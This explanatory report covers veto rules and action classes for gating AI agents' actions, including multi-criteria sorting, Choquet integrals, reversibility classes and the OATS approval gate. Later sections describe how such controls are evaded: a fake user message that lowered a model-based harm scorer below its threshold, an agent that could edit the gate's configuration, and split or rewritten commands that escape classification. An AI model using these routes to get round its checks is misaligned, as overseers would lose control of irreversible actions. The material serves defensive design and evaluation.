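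ELECTRE TRI, which dates from 1992, uses the same idea to sort options into categories such as acceptable and unacceptable. It compares each option with a limiting profile, an imaginary case on the border between two categories. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) sets out the calculation step by step. The example below applies it to risk, with illustrative thresholds, equal weights of 0.25 and a borderline payment that scores 0.6 on every criterion.

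1. **Concordance on each criterion.** Let e be the amount by which the payment's risk score exceeds the borderline score. The criterion fully supports the payment (c = 1) if e is no more than an indifference threshold q, here 0.05. It gives no support (c = 0) if e is at least a preference threshold p, here 0.1. In between, c = (p − e)/(p − q). Authority, budget and freshness support the supplier payment fully, and payee verification, with e = 0.3, does not support it.
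2. **Overall concordance.** The weighted sum of these values is C = 0.25 × (1 + 0 + 1 + 1) = 0.75.
3. **Discordance on each criterion.** A criterion does not oppose the payment (d = 0) if e is at most p, and opposes it completely (d = 1) if e reaches the veto threshold v, here 0.3. In between, d = (e − p)/(v − p). Payee verification opposes the payment completely.
4. **Credibility index.** The index σ starts at C. For every criterion whose discordance is greater than C, the method multiplies it by (1 − d)/(1 − C). One complete opposition makes this factor zero, so σ = 0.
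5. **Cutting level.** The payment is acceptable if σ is at least λ, a level between 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.7, the system refuses it.

Without the discordance step, the payment would have a credibility of 0.75 and go ahead. The result also depends on where the company sets the veto threshold.

| Veto threshold v | Discordance of payee verification | Credibility σ | Verdict at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
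| 0.30 | 1 | 0 | Refused |
| 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Refused |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.75 | Authorised |

In the last row, the discordance has no effect because it is lower than the overall concordance. If a company set the veto threshold above 0.4, no risk score could produce complete opposition, because no score can exceed the borderline of 0.6 by more than 0.4.

With v = 0.3 and nothing else wrong, the method refuses the action once the payee score reaches about 0.853. Between 0.65 and 0.853, payee verification gives less than full support, but the other three criteria can outweigh it. The method therefore allows an action with a moderate failure on one criterion but refuses one with a severe failure, which suits criteria that are a matter of degree. It also removes the sharp difference between scores of 0.59 and 0.61, since both count as full support, although the cutting level still creates an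 abrupt change elsewhere.

*A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models* (Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot, 2021) describes a simpler version in the style of the original ELECTRE I. Support and veto are both yes-or-no for each criterion, and an option is acceptable if the supporting criteria have a total weight of at least λ and no criterion vetoes it. This version is easier to explain to someone whose payment the system has refused.

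Using the optimistic version of ELECTRE TRI can cancel the veto. The pessimistic version, used above, requires an option to outrank the limiting profile, whereas the optimistic version accepts an option unless the profile strictly outranks it. Here the profile is the borderline payment. The veto on payee verification prevents the supplier payment from outranking it, but the borderline payment doesn't outrank the supplier payment either, because it is much worse on authority, budget and freshness. The optimistic version therefore authorises the supplier payment despite the veto. A designer who wants a veto to stop payments needs the pessimistic version.

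ELECTRE TRI also requires many settings. By Ersek Uyanık's count, n criteria and p categories need 3n + np + 1 parameters. With four criteria and two categories that is 21, while the conjunction needs four ceilings. Ersek Uyanık also cites a warning by Rogers and Bruen (1998) that ELECTRE can be unreasonable when its thresholds are too subjective. A company can't simply reuse the weights from an old scoring system, because a weight in ELECTRE sets how much a criterion's vote counts, not how much of one criterion makes up for another.

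### Two meanings of "non-compensatory"

Papers on decision rules use "non-compensatory" in two senses. Under the strict definition that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn gave in 1976, a preference between two options depends only on which criteria favour each option, not on how much. For authorisation, this means that the verdict depends only on which criteria pass. If the ceiling for a payee score is 0.6, a score of 0.61 counts the same as 0.99, and 0.01 counts the same as 0.59.

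In the other sense, which matches the definition of a non-compensatory rule used so far, no score on other criteria can offset a failed one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) uses this sense when it proposes "non-compensatory acceptance gates" for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The gates are meant to prevent high overall accuracy from hiding a wrong amount or a lost minus sign. They test an upper bound on the error rate, not the observed rate, so the software can fail a gate even if it made no errors in a small test.

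Majority sorting is non-compensatory in Fishburn's sense but not in the other. It is the version of ELECTRE TRI with pass/fail criteria and no veto, and it accepts an option if the criteria that the option passes have a total weight of at least λ. With equal weights and λ = 0.7, the supplier payment passes three of the four criteria, has a total of 0.75 and goes ahead. The rule meets Fishburn's definition because the verdict would be the same for any payee score from 0.6 to 1, but it still lets three passes offset a failure.

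| Rule | Does only the pattern of passes and fails count? | Is it impossible to offset a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Yes | Yes |
| Majority sorting with λ = 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Ceilings, plus a limit on the average | No | Yes |
| Weighted average at a threshold of 0.5 | No | No |

When a rule combines a ceiling on each score with a limit of 0.5 on the average, a payment with four scores of 0.59 and a payment with four scores of 0.1 can both pass every ceiling, but only the first exceeds the limit on the average. Calling a system "non-compensatory" therefore doesn't show that it contains a veto. Majority sorting can contain one if its cutting level λ is high enough, under the same threshold condition as a weighted sum of pass/fail signals. With four equal weights, any λ above 0.75 requires every criterion to pass.

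### Recognising a veto from decisions

If a better score never turns an authorisation into a refusal, as is true of every rule above, one can find a veto from a system's decisions without knowing its formula. To find out whether a payee score of 0.9 triggers a veto, one can test a payment with that score and a perfect score on everything else. If the system refuses it, it will refuse every payment with an unverified payee, whatever the other scores. The weighted average with a threshold of 0.5 authorises the test payment, whose combined risk is only 0.225, so it gives the payee score no veto. The geometric mean, at about 0.56, also authorises the payment.

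Bouyssou and Marchant also start from decisions in *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, I* (2005). They studied which divisions of options into two categories can come from a noncompensatory sorting model, a generalisation of majority sorting. In the model, each criterion has good and bad levels, and an option is acceptable if it has good levels on every criterion in at least one "sufficient coalition", a designated set of criteria. These coalitions need not come from weights. The sequel, *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM II* (2005), extends the analysis to more than two categories, with and without veto effects.

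One of the axioms in this work, linearity, ensures that the levels of each criterion have a consistent order from worse to better. Suppose x and y are two levels of one criterion, and a and b are two sets of ratings on all the other criteria. If the system accepts x with a, and y with b, it must also accept either y with a or x with b.

A rule about currency could violate the axiom. Suppose a company accepts euro payments to domestic suppliers and dollar payments to foreign ones, but refuses the reverse. Neither currency is better in itself, so "currency" can't be a criterion with a ceiling. The company would need a criterion such as "the currency matches the supplier's country", which a payment either passes or fails.

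Rules with vetoes and rules with trade-offs can both satisfy linearity, which, as Bouyssou and colleagues explain, characterises a very general model that includes additive scores as a special case. They differ in how many levels of a criterion affect the decisions. Noncompensatory sorting without veto distinguishes at most two levels of each criterion, good and bad, because exchanging one good level for another never changes the decision. A veto adds at most one more, a level so bad that no acceptable option has it. A weighted average can distinguish many more. For example, with equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, a payee score of 0.9 is tolerable if the other three scores total less than 1.1, and a score of 0.7 is tolerable if they total less than 1.3.

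"Without veto" in these papers means only that the model has no separate veto levels. A criterion still has a veto if it belongs to every sufficient coalition. For example, a company could require payee verification and any two of the other three criteria. Failing payee verification would then always lead to refusal, while failing budget alone would not. But specifying the sufficient coalitions is hard when there are many criteria. Ersek Uyanık puts the number of possible sets of sufficient coalitions at 168 for four criteria and more than 2.4 trillion for seven.

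Bouyssou and colleagues also show that the formula does not need a veto threshold. They prove that a version of ELECTRE TRI with several limiting profiles has an equivalent model without vetoes if the number of profiles is unlimited. This model accepts any option that meets every requirement of at least one profile.

Their worked example has three criteria scored from 0 to 10, where higher is better, two profiles and a veto threshold of 4. Rewritten in this form, the rule has no veto threshold and 12 profiles, including (7, 6, 2), (4, 3, 7) and (2, 5, 7). The lowest scores in the 12 profiles are 2 on the first criterion, 3 on the second and 2 on the third. A lower score on any criterion leads to refusal whatever the other scores are, so each criterion still has a veto. The rewritten rule is less practical, because the list grows to 192 profiles when scores have one decimal place.

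### Vetoes within a combined score

In the theory of aggregation functions, a veto has a precise meaning that does not depend on a refusal threshold. Marichal, in *On tolerant or intolerant character of interacting criteria in aggregation*, defines a veto as a criterion that bounds the overall score from above. In terms of safety scores, criterion i has a veto if

F(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) ≤ sᵢ for all possible scores.

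A criterion has a veto if an action's overall safety score can never be higher than its score on that criterion. The opposite is a favour, where the overall score can never be lower than the score on the criterion. The geometric mean gives no criterion a veto. For example, the supplier payment scores 0.505 overall even though it scores only 0.1 on payee verification.

The Choquet integral, which *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008) describes as a generalisation of the weighted sum, can give a veto to one criterion while the others still compensate for one another. It assigns a weight μ to every set of criteria instead of only to each criterion. The full set has weight 1, the empty set has weight 0, and adding a criterion to a set never lowers its weight. With the safety scores in order from lowest to highest, the formula is

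F = s₍₁₎μ(A₁) + (s₍₂₎ − s₍₁₎)μ(A₂) + … + (s₍ₙ₎ − s₍ₙ₋₁₎)μ(Aₙ),

where A₁ contains all the criteria, A₂ all except the one with the lowest score, and so on. If the weight of a set is always the sum of the weights of its members, the result is an ordinary weighted average.

According to *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016), which credits the condition to Grabisch (1997), criterion i has a veto if μ(A) = 0 for every set A that does not contain i. This is because once the calculation reaches scores higher than criterion i's, the remaining sets no longer contain i, so they add nothing to the overall score.

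A company can give payee verification a veto by setting μ to a quarter of the number of criteria in any set that includes it, and to 0 for any other set. For the supplier payment, this gives F = 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the payment. With these weights, the integral is equivalent to lowering every score above the payee score to that score and then taking the average. If the safety score for payee verification were 0.9 and the invoice were old enough to score 0.3 for freshness, the result would be 0.725, the same as the ordinary average. High scores on other criteria can therefore compensate for an old invoice but not for an unverified payee.

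An ordinary weighted average meets Grabisch's condition only if criterion i has all the weight. This is much stricter than the threshold condition for pass/fail signals, because the bound has to hold for every combination of scores, not just at the point of decision. If every criterion is to have a veto, only the full set can have a positive weight, and the integral becomes the minimum of the safety scores, which corresponds to the maximum of the risk scores.

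A criterion has a favour if μ(A) = 1 for every set A that contains it. One criterion can't have a veto while another has a favour, because the set containing only the favoured criterion would need a weight of both 0 and 1. A company that wants an emergency override to overrule the payee check therefore has to give up the payee check's veto, at least within a single integral.

A rule can also block an action when a certain number of criteria fail, whichever they are. *k-intolerant capacities and Choquet integrals* (Marichal, 2003) defines a function as at most k-intolerant if its result never exceeds the kth lowest score. Every criterion has a veto when k = 1, but when k = 2 one bad score need not block the action, although two will. The supplier payment's second-lowest safety score is 0.8, so a rule with k = 2 could still authorise it.

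### Ratings such as low, medium and high

Averaging scores assumes that the distances between them are meaningful. Many assessments use ordinal scales, such as low, medium and high, which provide only an order, so any numbers that preserve that order are equally correct. Marichal's example is an air quality scale from 1 (unhealthy) to 5 (excellent), which could just as well use 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23.

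Suppose one payment is rated high risk on payee verification and low on the other three criteria, while a second is rated medium on three criteria and low on one. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the averages are 1.5 and 1.75, so the second payment looks riskier. If high counts as 10 instead, the averages are 3.25 and 1.75, and the first looks riskier. The ratings are the same in both cases, so comparing the averages has no meaning beyond the choice of numbers. The maximum rating is high for the first payment and medium for the second, whatever numbers are assigned to the levels.

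Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, make this point in general. The arithmetic mean is not permissible on ordinal scales, while the median and other statistics based on order are. If the result is to be on the same scale as the ratings, and a higher rating may never lower it, the only candidates are combinations of maximum and minimum. One such combination sets the overall risk at

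max(payee verification, min(budget, freshness)).

Payee verification has a veto here, and budget and freshness can stop a payment only together.

The problem affects some of the schemes for agents. The Skill Agentic Risk Score puts five ratings from 0 to 3 into a weighted sum, which is meaningful only if the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 0 to 1. Besanson's five outcomes have a clear order, but the numbers attached to them are a choice. If escalation counted as 0.1 instead of 0.25, one escalation and two admissions would no longer tie with three substitutions. But the combination with the escalation would total 2.1, still more than the 2.0 for two substitutions at 0.75 each and a degraded action at 0.5.

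A designer could make the numbers meaningful to add by giving them a real unit, such as expected loss in euros. The argument about scales also counts against averages without supporting vetoes. For example, the median is meaningful on an ordinal scale, but a rule based on it would authorise the payment to the unverified payee, because that payment's median rating is low.

The maximum requires all criteria to share one scale. If "medium" on budget means a slight overspend and "medium" on payee verification means an unanswered telephone call, the two may not be equally serious. The conjunction compares each rating only with the ceiling for that criterion, so a company can rate authority as yes or no, freshness in days and payee verification in words, and reach a verdict without converting them to a common scale.

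## What is a class-level veto, and how is one built?

A ceiling on a single criterion gives that criterion a veto. A class-level veto belongs to a group, but the phrase has no settled definition, and designers group three different things. Some sort actions into classes and hold every action in certain classes, regardless of its scores. Others sort the criteria into classes, give each class a combined score and a ceiling, and stop any action that exceeds one of the ceilings. A third design has several evaluators judge an action and gives some of the evaluators a veto over certain classes of change.

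These designs can lead to different decisions about the supplier payment. A veto on all payments by agents stops it even after someone has confirmed the bank account, while a veto on a class of criteria can let it through before anyone has done so.

### Vetoes on classes of action

One way to sort actions is by how hard they are to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) define five reversibility classes in *Can You Undo It?* and suggest a policy for each.

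| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
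| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the result or compensate for it | Never act autonomously |

An action belongs in R1 only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the acting party has the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Sending a message to an outsider is therefore R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

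The classifier uses a registry and a set of rules, not a language model. The registry gives each tool a base class for its broadest effect, and the rules can assign a lower class when a call's arguments limit it to a narrower use, such as previewing a file edit without making it. If a call has several effects, the most serious one determines the class. Once an agent has read data in a session, any call that could send data out becomes R4 unless every destination is on an approved list.

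The software's default is simpler than the suggested policy. It asks a person about any action in R2, R3 or R4, and leaves R0 and R1 to existing permissions. An irreversible action therefore gets the same response as a compensable one, unless the company configures the software to deny the higher classes.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, classify actions by their consequences. They describe the Open Agent Trust System (OATS), a gate that their company, Pheo, sells. It has 33 consequence classes, such as writing documentation, changing a software dependency, reading credentials and deploying to production. The classes have a published order of severity, and the rule for a command c is

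class(c) = the most severe class whose test c meets, or shell_exec if c meets none,

where shell_exec is the class for ordinary commands. Suppose an agent issues a single command that installs a package and then prints a file of passwords. The command meets the tests for a dependency change and for credential access. Credential access is more severe, so the whole command belongs to that class. If OATS averaged the severities instead, harmless steps could dilute a dangerous one. Under the actual rule an extra match can raise the class but never lower it. When Taneja and Weber added harmless steps before and after 15 test commands, OATS still classified all 15 correctly.

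The class also determines whether an agent can ever be allowed to act without human approval. OATS holds a new kind of action for approval and counts consecutive approvals separately for each class on each resource, such as a code repository. After enough approvals, the class "graduates", and the agent may perform actions of that class on that resource without asking. Only the 20 classes with a severity rank below 75 can graduate. The class-level veto in OATS is the rule that the other 13 never do. These classes include running downloaded code, reading credentials, destructive commands and deployments.

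The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes 12 classes of action for financial agents, graded by reversibility and consequence. The class "move funds" is graded irreversible. Each agent has a profile that lists its permitted and prohibited classes, and adding a class with more serious consequences ordinarily voids the profile. An accounts agent whose profile prohibits moving funds could still prepare the supplier payment for a person to make, because drafting is a separate, fully reversible class.

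A system can sort actions into classes without giving any class a veto. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts them into seven classes, with an order of priority for actions that fit more than one. A payment above a fixed monetary cap is "monetary-high", but if it also binds an outside party it becomes "external-commit", because the company cannot reverse a third party's obligation on its own. Chen's system still executes an action in either class if a risk reserve can cover the action's estimated cost. The class only determines the fallback when the reserve is too small. A large payment then becomes a draft for human approval, and an external commitment goes to a designated person.

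### Vetoes on classes of criteria

A company can instead group its criteria into classes and refuse an action if the combined score of any class reaches that class's ceiling. Suppose authority and budget form a "permission" class, payee verification and freshness form an "evidence" class, and each class has a ceiling of 0.6.

A veto on each class prevents compensation between classes but not within a class. If the combined score for a class is an average, the supplier payment scores 0.15 on permission and (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 on evidence. The recent invoice has offset the unverified payee, and both class scores are below 0.6, so the payment goes ahead. If the combined score is the maximum, evidence scores 0.9 and the system stops the payment.

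If the class score is an average, no payee score could cause a refusal while the invoice is perfectly fresh. The payee score makes up half of the class score, so even a payee score of 1 would bring the class score only to 0.5. Pairing payee verification with a different criterion does not help either, since the average is again 0.5 with authority and 0.55 with budget.

Zabolotnii's threshold condition also applies here, with the class's ceiling as the refusal threshold. A class of two equally weighted pass/fail criteria needs a ceiling of at most 0.5, and a class of five needs one of at most 0.2. Payee verification could keep the ceiling of 0.6 if it were the only criterion in its class.

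There are rules between the average and the maximum. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms from language models, uses one called log-sum-exp to combine the scores of three judges. For n risk scores it is

L = t × ln[(e^(r₁/t) + e^(r₂/t) + … + e^(rₙ/t)) / n],

where t is a positive setting. A small t brings the result close to the maximum, and a large t brings it close to the average. *SHARP* uses t = 0.2. The next table applies the three rules to the evidence class, first as it stands and then with three more criteria that also score 0.1.

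| Rule within the class | Two criteria: 0.9, 0.1 | Five criteria: 0.9 and four scores of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50, passes | 0.26, passes |
| Log-sum-exp, t = 0.2 | 0.76, stopped | 0.59, passes |
| Maximum | 0.90, stopped | 0.90, stopped |

Log-sum-exp stops the payment in the class of two but lets it through in the class of five, because the formula still divides by the number of criteria. Unlike the maximum, log-sum-exp would require a company to recheck its ceilings whenever it added a criterion to a class.

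Taking the worst score at one stage is not enough if a later stage averages it with others. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) rates language models, and its worst-case option keeps each test item's lowest safety score across several conditions, then averages these scores over a cluster of items. A company could make the same mistake with payments. Suppose it ran three checks on the payee, got risk scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and kept the worst. If it then averaged that 0.9 with the freshness score of 0.1, the class would score 0.5 and the payment would pass.

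Compensation inside a class can be deliberate. A telephone call to the supplier and a match in a bank's register are two ways to establish the same fact, and a company might accept strong evidence from one in place of the other. Averaging makes sense for criteria that can substitute for one another. Payee verification and freshness concern different facts, so neither can substitute for the other.

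A model can include a veto and still allow trade-offs, as with the Choquet integral. *A theoretical look at ordinal classification methods based on reference sets* (2021) considers a model in which one option counts as at least as good as another if its overall value is at least as high and no veto condition applies. For payments, the overall value could be a weighted average of all four criteria, and the veto condition could be a breach in the evidence class under the maximum.

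### Vetoes held by evaluators

He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, give the veto to evaluators. Their framework covers changes that agents propose to cloud systems, such as shutting down a server. Several evaluators examine the same structured record of the proposal, and each approves, rejects or abstains. The class of the change determines which of them hold a veto. The rule has three outcomes:

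- Reject the change if any evaluator with a veto rejects it, or if the number of rejections reaches a threshold r.
- Approve it if no evaluator with a veto rejects it, there are fewer than r rejections and there are at least k approvals.
- Escalate it in every other case.

The prototype has seven evaluators of five kinds. Two check policy, two check the state of systems that depend on the target, one rates risk, one simulates the effects and one refers the change to a human reviewer. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three kinds. When the change affects a protected resource, the two dependency evaluators and the human reviewer also hold a veto.

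Suppose an agent requests permission to shut down a server, the change is high-risk and r is 2. The two policy evaluators, the risk evaluator and the simulator approve. One dependency evaluator rejects, because other systems still use the server, and the remaining two abstain. There are four approvals from three kinds of evaluator and only one rejection, so the system approves the change. If the server is a protected resource, the system rejects the change on the same votes.

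He and Yu use several kinds of evaluator because each can fail differently. A policy evaluator may apply the written rule correctly but miss a recent change in which systems depend on the server. Without a veto, four evaluators that lack this fact can outvote the one that has it.

However, a veto takes effect only if its holder rejects the proposal. If the dependency evaluator in the example abstained too, the four approvals would be enough even for a protected server, although no evaluator with a veto had approved. The prototype escalates a proposal when a required kind of evaluator is missing, but the veto is fail-closed only if a company makes sure that an abstention counts as missing.

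A company could use the same design for payments. The evaluator that checks bank accounts might hold a veto over the first payment to any supplier but only an ordinary vote on later payments to the same account.

### Refusal, referral and unclassified actions

A veto holds the action, but the designer still has to choose whether to block it or refer it to a person. *Right-to-Act* (2026) leaves this choice to each working system. The choice matters because a referred action can still go ahead. A person may explicitly authorise an R4 action, for example, since the class rules out only autonomous execution. OATS uses both outcomes. In a live test, agents issued 25 commands in classes that never graduate, and the gate blocked 22 and referred three to a person.

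Referral protects a company only if the reviewer pays attention. Hsu and colleagues would therefore check approval logs as well as settings. If the logs show that people approve everything by reflex, their scheme classifies the agent as one that handles whole tasks by itself, even if the software requires approval for each important action. They also suggest occasionally inserting harmless but incorrect proposals to measure how many reviewers catch. A company that refers all payments to one busy manager could use this test to find out how carefully the manager reviews them.

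The schemes treat unclassified actions differently. Waghmare and Sufi put a call that the classifier does not recognise in R4, so under their suggested policy it can never run autonomously. OATS puts it in shell_exec. This is fail-closed at first, because OATS holds an ordinary command until the agent has a record of approvals. But shell_exec can graduate, and after that any unrecognised command on that resource runs without review. Allowing shell_exec to graduate reduces interruptions, since 145 of the 170 commands that OATS stopped in the live test were in that class.

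A check can also be missing because someone decided it did not apply. Zabolotnii lets a gate skipped for this reason count as passed only if the stored policy records the gate's scope and why it was left out.

### Who may lower a class?

In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the organisation that runs the agent may raise or lower an action's class if it records a reason. It may not lower the class of a disclosure, because a disclosure cannot be undone once outsiders have read it. A backup can justify a lower class for some other actions, such as file edits, but not for payments. The organisation can move a file edit to R1 by declaring what the system will save, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. The system must confirm the backup before the edit, and if the backup fails, the original class applies. In all 12 trials without a working backup, the edit returned to R4 and the system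 withheld it.

OATS never changes the class itself. Human approvals can end the hold on a class that is able to graduate, and Taneja and Weber work out how many approvals this should take. If an agent's actions fail independently at a rate ε, the probability of N clean runs in a row is (1 − ε)^N. To rule out a failure rate of ε or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, which gives

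N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε), rounded up.

A company that tolerates a 5% failure rate for ordinary commands needs 59 clean runs, and one that tolerates 2% for changes to business logic needs 149. If it tolerates no failures, no finite number of clean runs is enough, which is the argument for classes that never graduate. The product uses ten approvals for every class that can graduate, which doesn't rule out failure rates of up to 25.9% at the same confidence level.

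Even 59 approvals are weaker evidence than the formula implies. Taneja and Weber point out that a human reviewed every counted run, and graduation removes that reviewer. The record may be clean only because the reviewer caught the agent's bad proposals.

The agent should not be able to influence its own class. Zabolotnii applies this rule to every learned component, and cites in support a study of a language model that scored the harmfulness of each tool call. The system halted any call that scored 3 or more out of 10. When testers added a fake message from the user, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 runs fell below the threshold. OATS avoids this attack because it reads only the command, not the text describing it. However, OATS does not protect its own installation, so an agent that can run commands on the same machine could edit the configuration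 that makes it consult the gate.

A large risk budget or an emergency can also tempt a company to get around a class. Chen fixes the cap on small payments in the contract, so that a company with a large risk budget cannot quietly treat large refunds as small ones. He and Yu allow an emergency policy to change the approval requirements, presumably including a veto. The system must still record the basis for the change, issue only a narrow, temporary permission and have the action reviewed afterwards.

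### How accurately do classifiers assign classes?

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The registry's labels are AI-assisted drafts. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, leaving out two for lack of evidence. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six.

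| Registry class | Tools rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The disagreement is greatest for R1, where it also matters most because this class lets an agent change something without asking first. The reviewer agreed with only one of the registry's 31 R1 labels. Under the reviewer's ratings, the software would ask a person about the other 30.

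These numbers do not give an error rate. Sufi is a co-author and, for 139 of the 148 tools, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. At least one proposal was wrong because it overlooked an option that lets a browser tool write to a file. Some of the disagreement also comes from definitions, such as whether an automatic notification means an outsider has seen the change. But if a co-author with AI help disagrees with the registry about the class of half the tools, another company could easily disagree with it too.

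Tool makers' descriptions are not a reliable substitute for the registry. MCP lets a server attach hints to a tool, for example that it only reads data. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into reversibility classes for 481 tools, and the classes differed from the registry's for 118. For 61 of those, the difference changed whether the software would ask a person for approval. For 20 of the 61, using the hints would have skipped an approval that the registry required, and 10 of these tools had a read-only hint but an R4 label.

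Experiments with actual tools showed that one label may not fit every use. The registry puts a commit in Git, a system that tracks versions of files, in R1 because a standard command undoes it. The command worked after an ordinary commit, but after a commit that completed a merge of two versions, it failed to restore the record of the unfinished merge in both trials. In another experiment, the class was correct when the agent acted but not after a colleague edited the file, because restoring the saved copy then erased the colleague's edits in all eight trials.

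Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an agent using one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 47 runs an attacker's hidden instructions had achieved their goal, and in 29 of these the researchers could identify the action responsible. The classifier with its session rule would have asked a person about all 29, while a simpler policy of asking before every write would have caught 18. In runs without an attack, the classifier would have made nine more requests than the simpler policy's 1,895. Without the assumption that a web request may leak data, the classifier would also have caught only 18, so the gain came from that one assumption more than from the five classes.

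The evidence on OATS comes from ClawHub, a public registry of agent skills. Taneja and Weber used OATS to look for skills whose instructions include an action in a class that never graduates. It flagged 705 of the 29,257 skills that every security scan had rated clean. The researchers checked 100 of these detections by hand and judged 92 correct. Five of the eight errors involved a download that another program formatted but did not run. The researchers checked only skills that OATS had flagged, so the number of forbidden instructions it missed is unknown.

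In the live test, an agent tried to install skills of this kind in a sandbox. It attempted a forbidden action for 23 of 53 skills, and OATS stopped it every time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the study took each command's class from the gate's own output and so would probably not have counted a forbidden action that the gate misclassified. One of the commands OATS stopped was harmless, because the dangerous words were in the text of a file the agent was writing.

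The researchers also checked 50 of the commands that OATS had held for review, and 49 had the right class. But nearly all the held commands were in shell_exec, the class for any command that meets no other test, so the check provides little evidence of how accurately commands are assigned to the dangerous classes.

A better test of missed actions used 59 rewritten commands that had the same effect as a known original. OATS gave 44 of them, or 75%, a class at least as severe as the original's. That is higher than the 52% average across the eight rewriting techniques because the easiest techniques had the most cases. OATS recognised every command inside a simple wrapper but only one of five with altered quotation marks. It missed all three commands that downloaded a script, made it executable and ran it as separate steps, because no single step counts as running downloaded code.

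Taneja and Weber's company sells OATS, and they did the checking themselves. They published the rewriting test so that others can repeat it with different gates.

### What a wrong class does to the guarantee

A class-level veto depends on how actions are labelled. If the gate works, no action labelled R4 runs autonomously, but this protects against all irreversible actions only if they all receive that label. A harmless action labelled R4 by mistake is held, which wastes someone's time. If an irreversible action is not labelled R4, the veto doesn't apply, and nothing else in the rule will stop the action unless the company has kept separate ceilings.

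A class-level veto is more sensitive to some errors than a weighted average is. In the supplier payment example, an error of 0.1 in one risk score changes the average by 0.025, which usually makes no difference. But if the payment is labelled "draft" instead of "move funds", a veto on moving funds doesn't apply to it. A company can reduce this danger by assigning the class based on which tool the agent calls, since a function that transfers money always belongs in the "move funds" class. This is harder for a tool that runs arbitrary commands.

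Small error rates also add up over repeated attempts. If a classifier recognises 99% of forbidden actions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it, so the real chance could be much higher.

In OATS, an action that the tests fail to recognise falls into shell_exec. Until shell_exec graduates, a person still sees the command and may notice the danger. After that, such commands run without anyone seeing them, even if their true class can never graduate. The 13 permanent vetoes therefore depend on the tests that recognise the vetoed classes.

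The other two designs have similar problems. He and Yu's prototype could treat a server without its protection tag as an ordinary resource, and the dependency evaluators then could not veto its shutdown. In the design that uses classes of criteria, a bad grouping can remove a veto even when every score is correct. For example, payee verification loses its veto if someone moves it into a large class that the system averages.

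An agent can produce an action that the classifier misses even if the agent isn't trying to evade it. In one of Taneja and Weber's tests, a skill's instructions gave a single command that downloaded and ran a script. When the command failed, the agent downloaded the script to a file and read it. This was a sensible precaution, but it also began the three-step sequence that OATS cannot recognise. Each step can even be performed by a different agent. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it. They classify the combined action because no single agent performs all of it.

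## Which guarantees survive when several gates are combined?

Even if every gate works correctly, a company still has to combine their results. Papers on agents claim five properties for conjunction, the rule that an action must pass every gate. Some follow from the definition, while others depend on how the company builds the system. Several fail once a gate can change the action or the agent takes more than one action.

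### Five claimed properties

Suppose that each gate returns pass, fail or unknown for a proposed action.

| Property | Definition | Does it follow from the conjunction? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing other checks cannot repair a breach | If one gate fails, the system holds the action whatever the other gates return | Yes |
| Order and repetition do not matter | Running the gates in another order, or running one twice, gives the same verdict | Yes, if running a gate changes nothing |
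| An extra gate never makes the system more permissive | Any action that passes the larger set of gates also passes the smaller set | Yes, if running a gate changes nothing |
| An unknown result blocks | If one gate returns unknown, the system holds the action | Only if the rule requires every gate to pass |
| A refusal names its cause | The record of a refusal identifies a gate that did not pass | No |

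Lavi proves the first property as a lemma called "monotonic rejection". The conjunction needs every gate to pass, so passing other gates cannot make up for failing one. The proof does little more than restate the definition, but it assumes that passing one gate cannot change the result of another. Suppose a telephone call made for another check also verifies the supplier's bank account. The payment can then go ahead, but only because the company has repaired the breach, not because something else has offset it.

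Besanson proves the second and third properties for gates with five possible responses, from admit to block, where the most restrictive response becomes the verdict. Reordering a list or repeating an item doesn't change its maximum, and adding an item can raise the maximum but never lower it. Besanson also confirmed this with 17,151 computer checks on combinations of up to four responses. The proof requires that the gates don't change the action, its context or the evidence.

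Because of the third property, which an average lacks, a legal department can add a gate to the payment system without letting through anything the finance department's gates would stop. The order of the gates can still affect the explanation for a refusal. If the system stops at the first failure, its report on an unauthorised payment to an unverified payee will include only the problem it checked for first.

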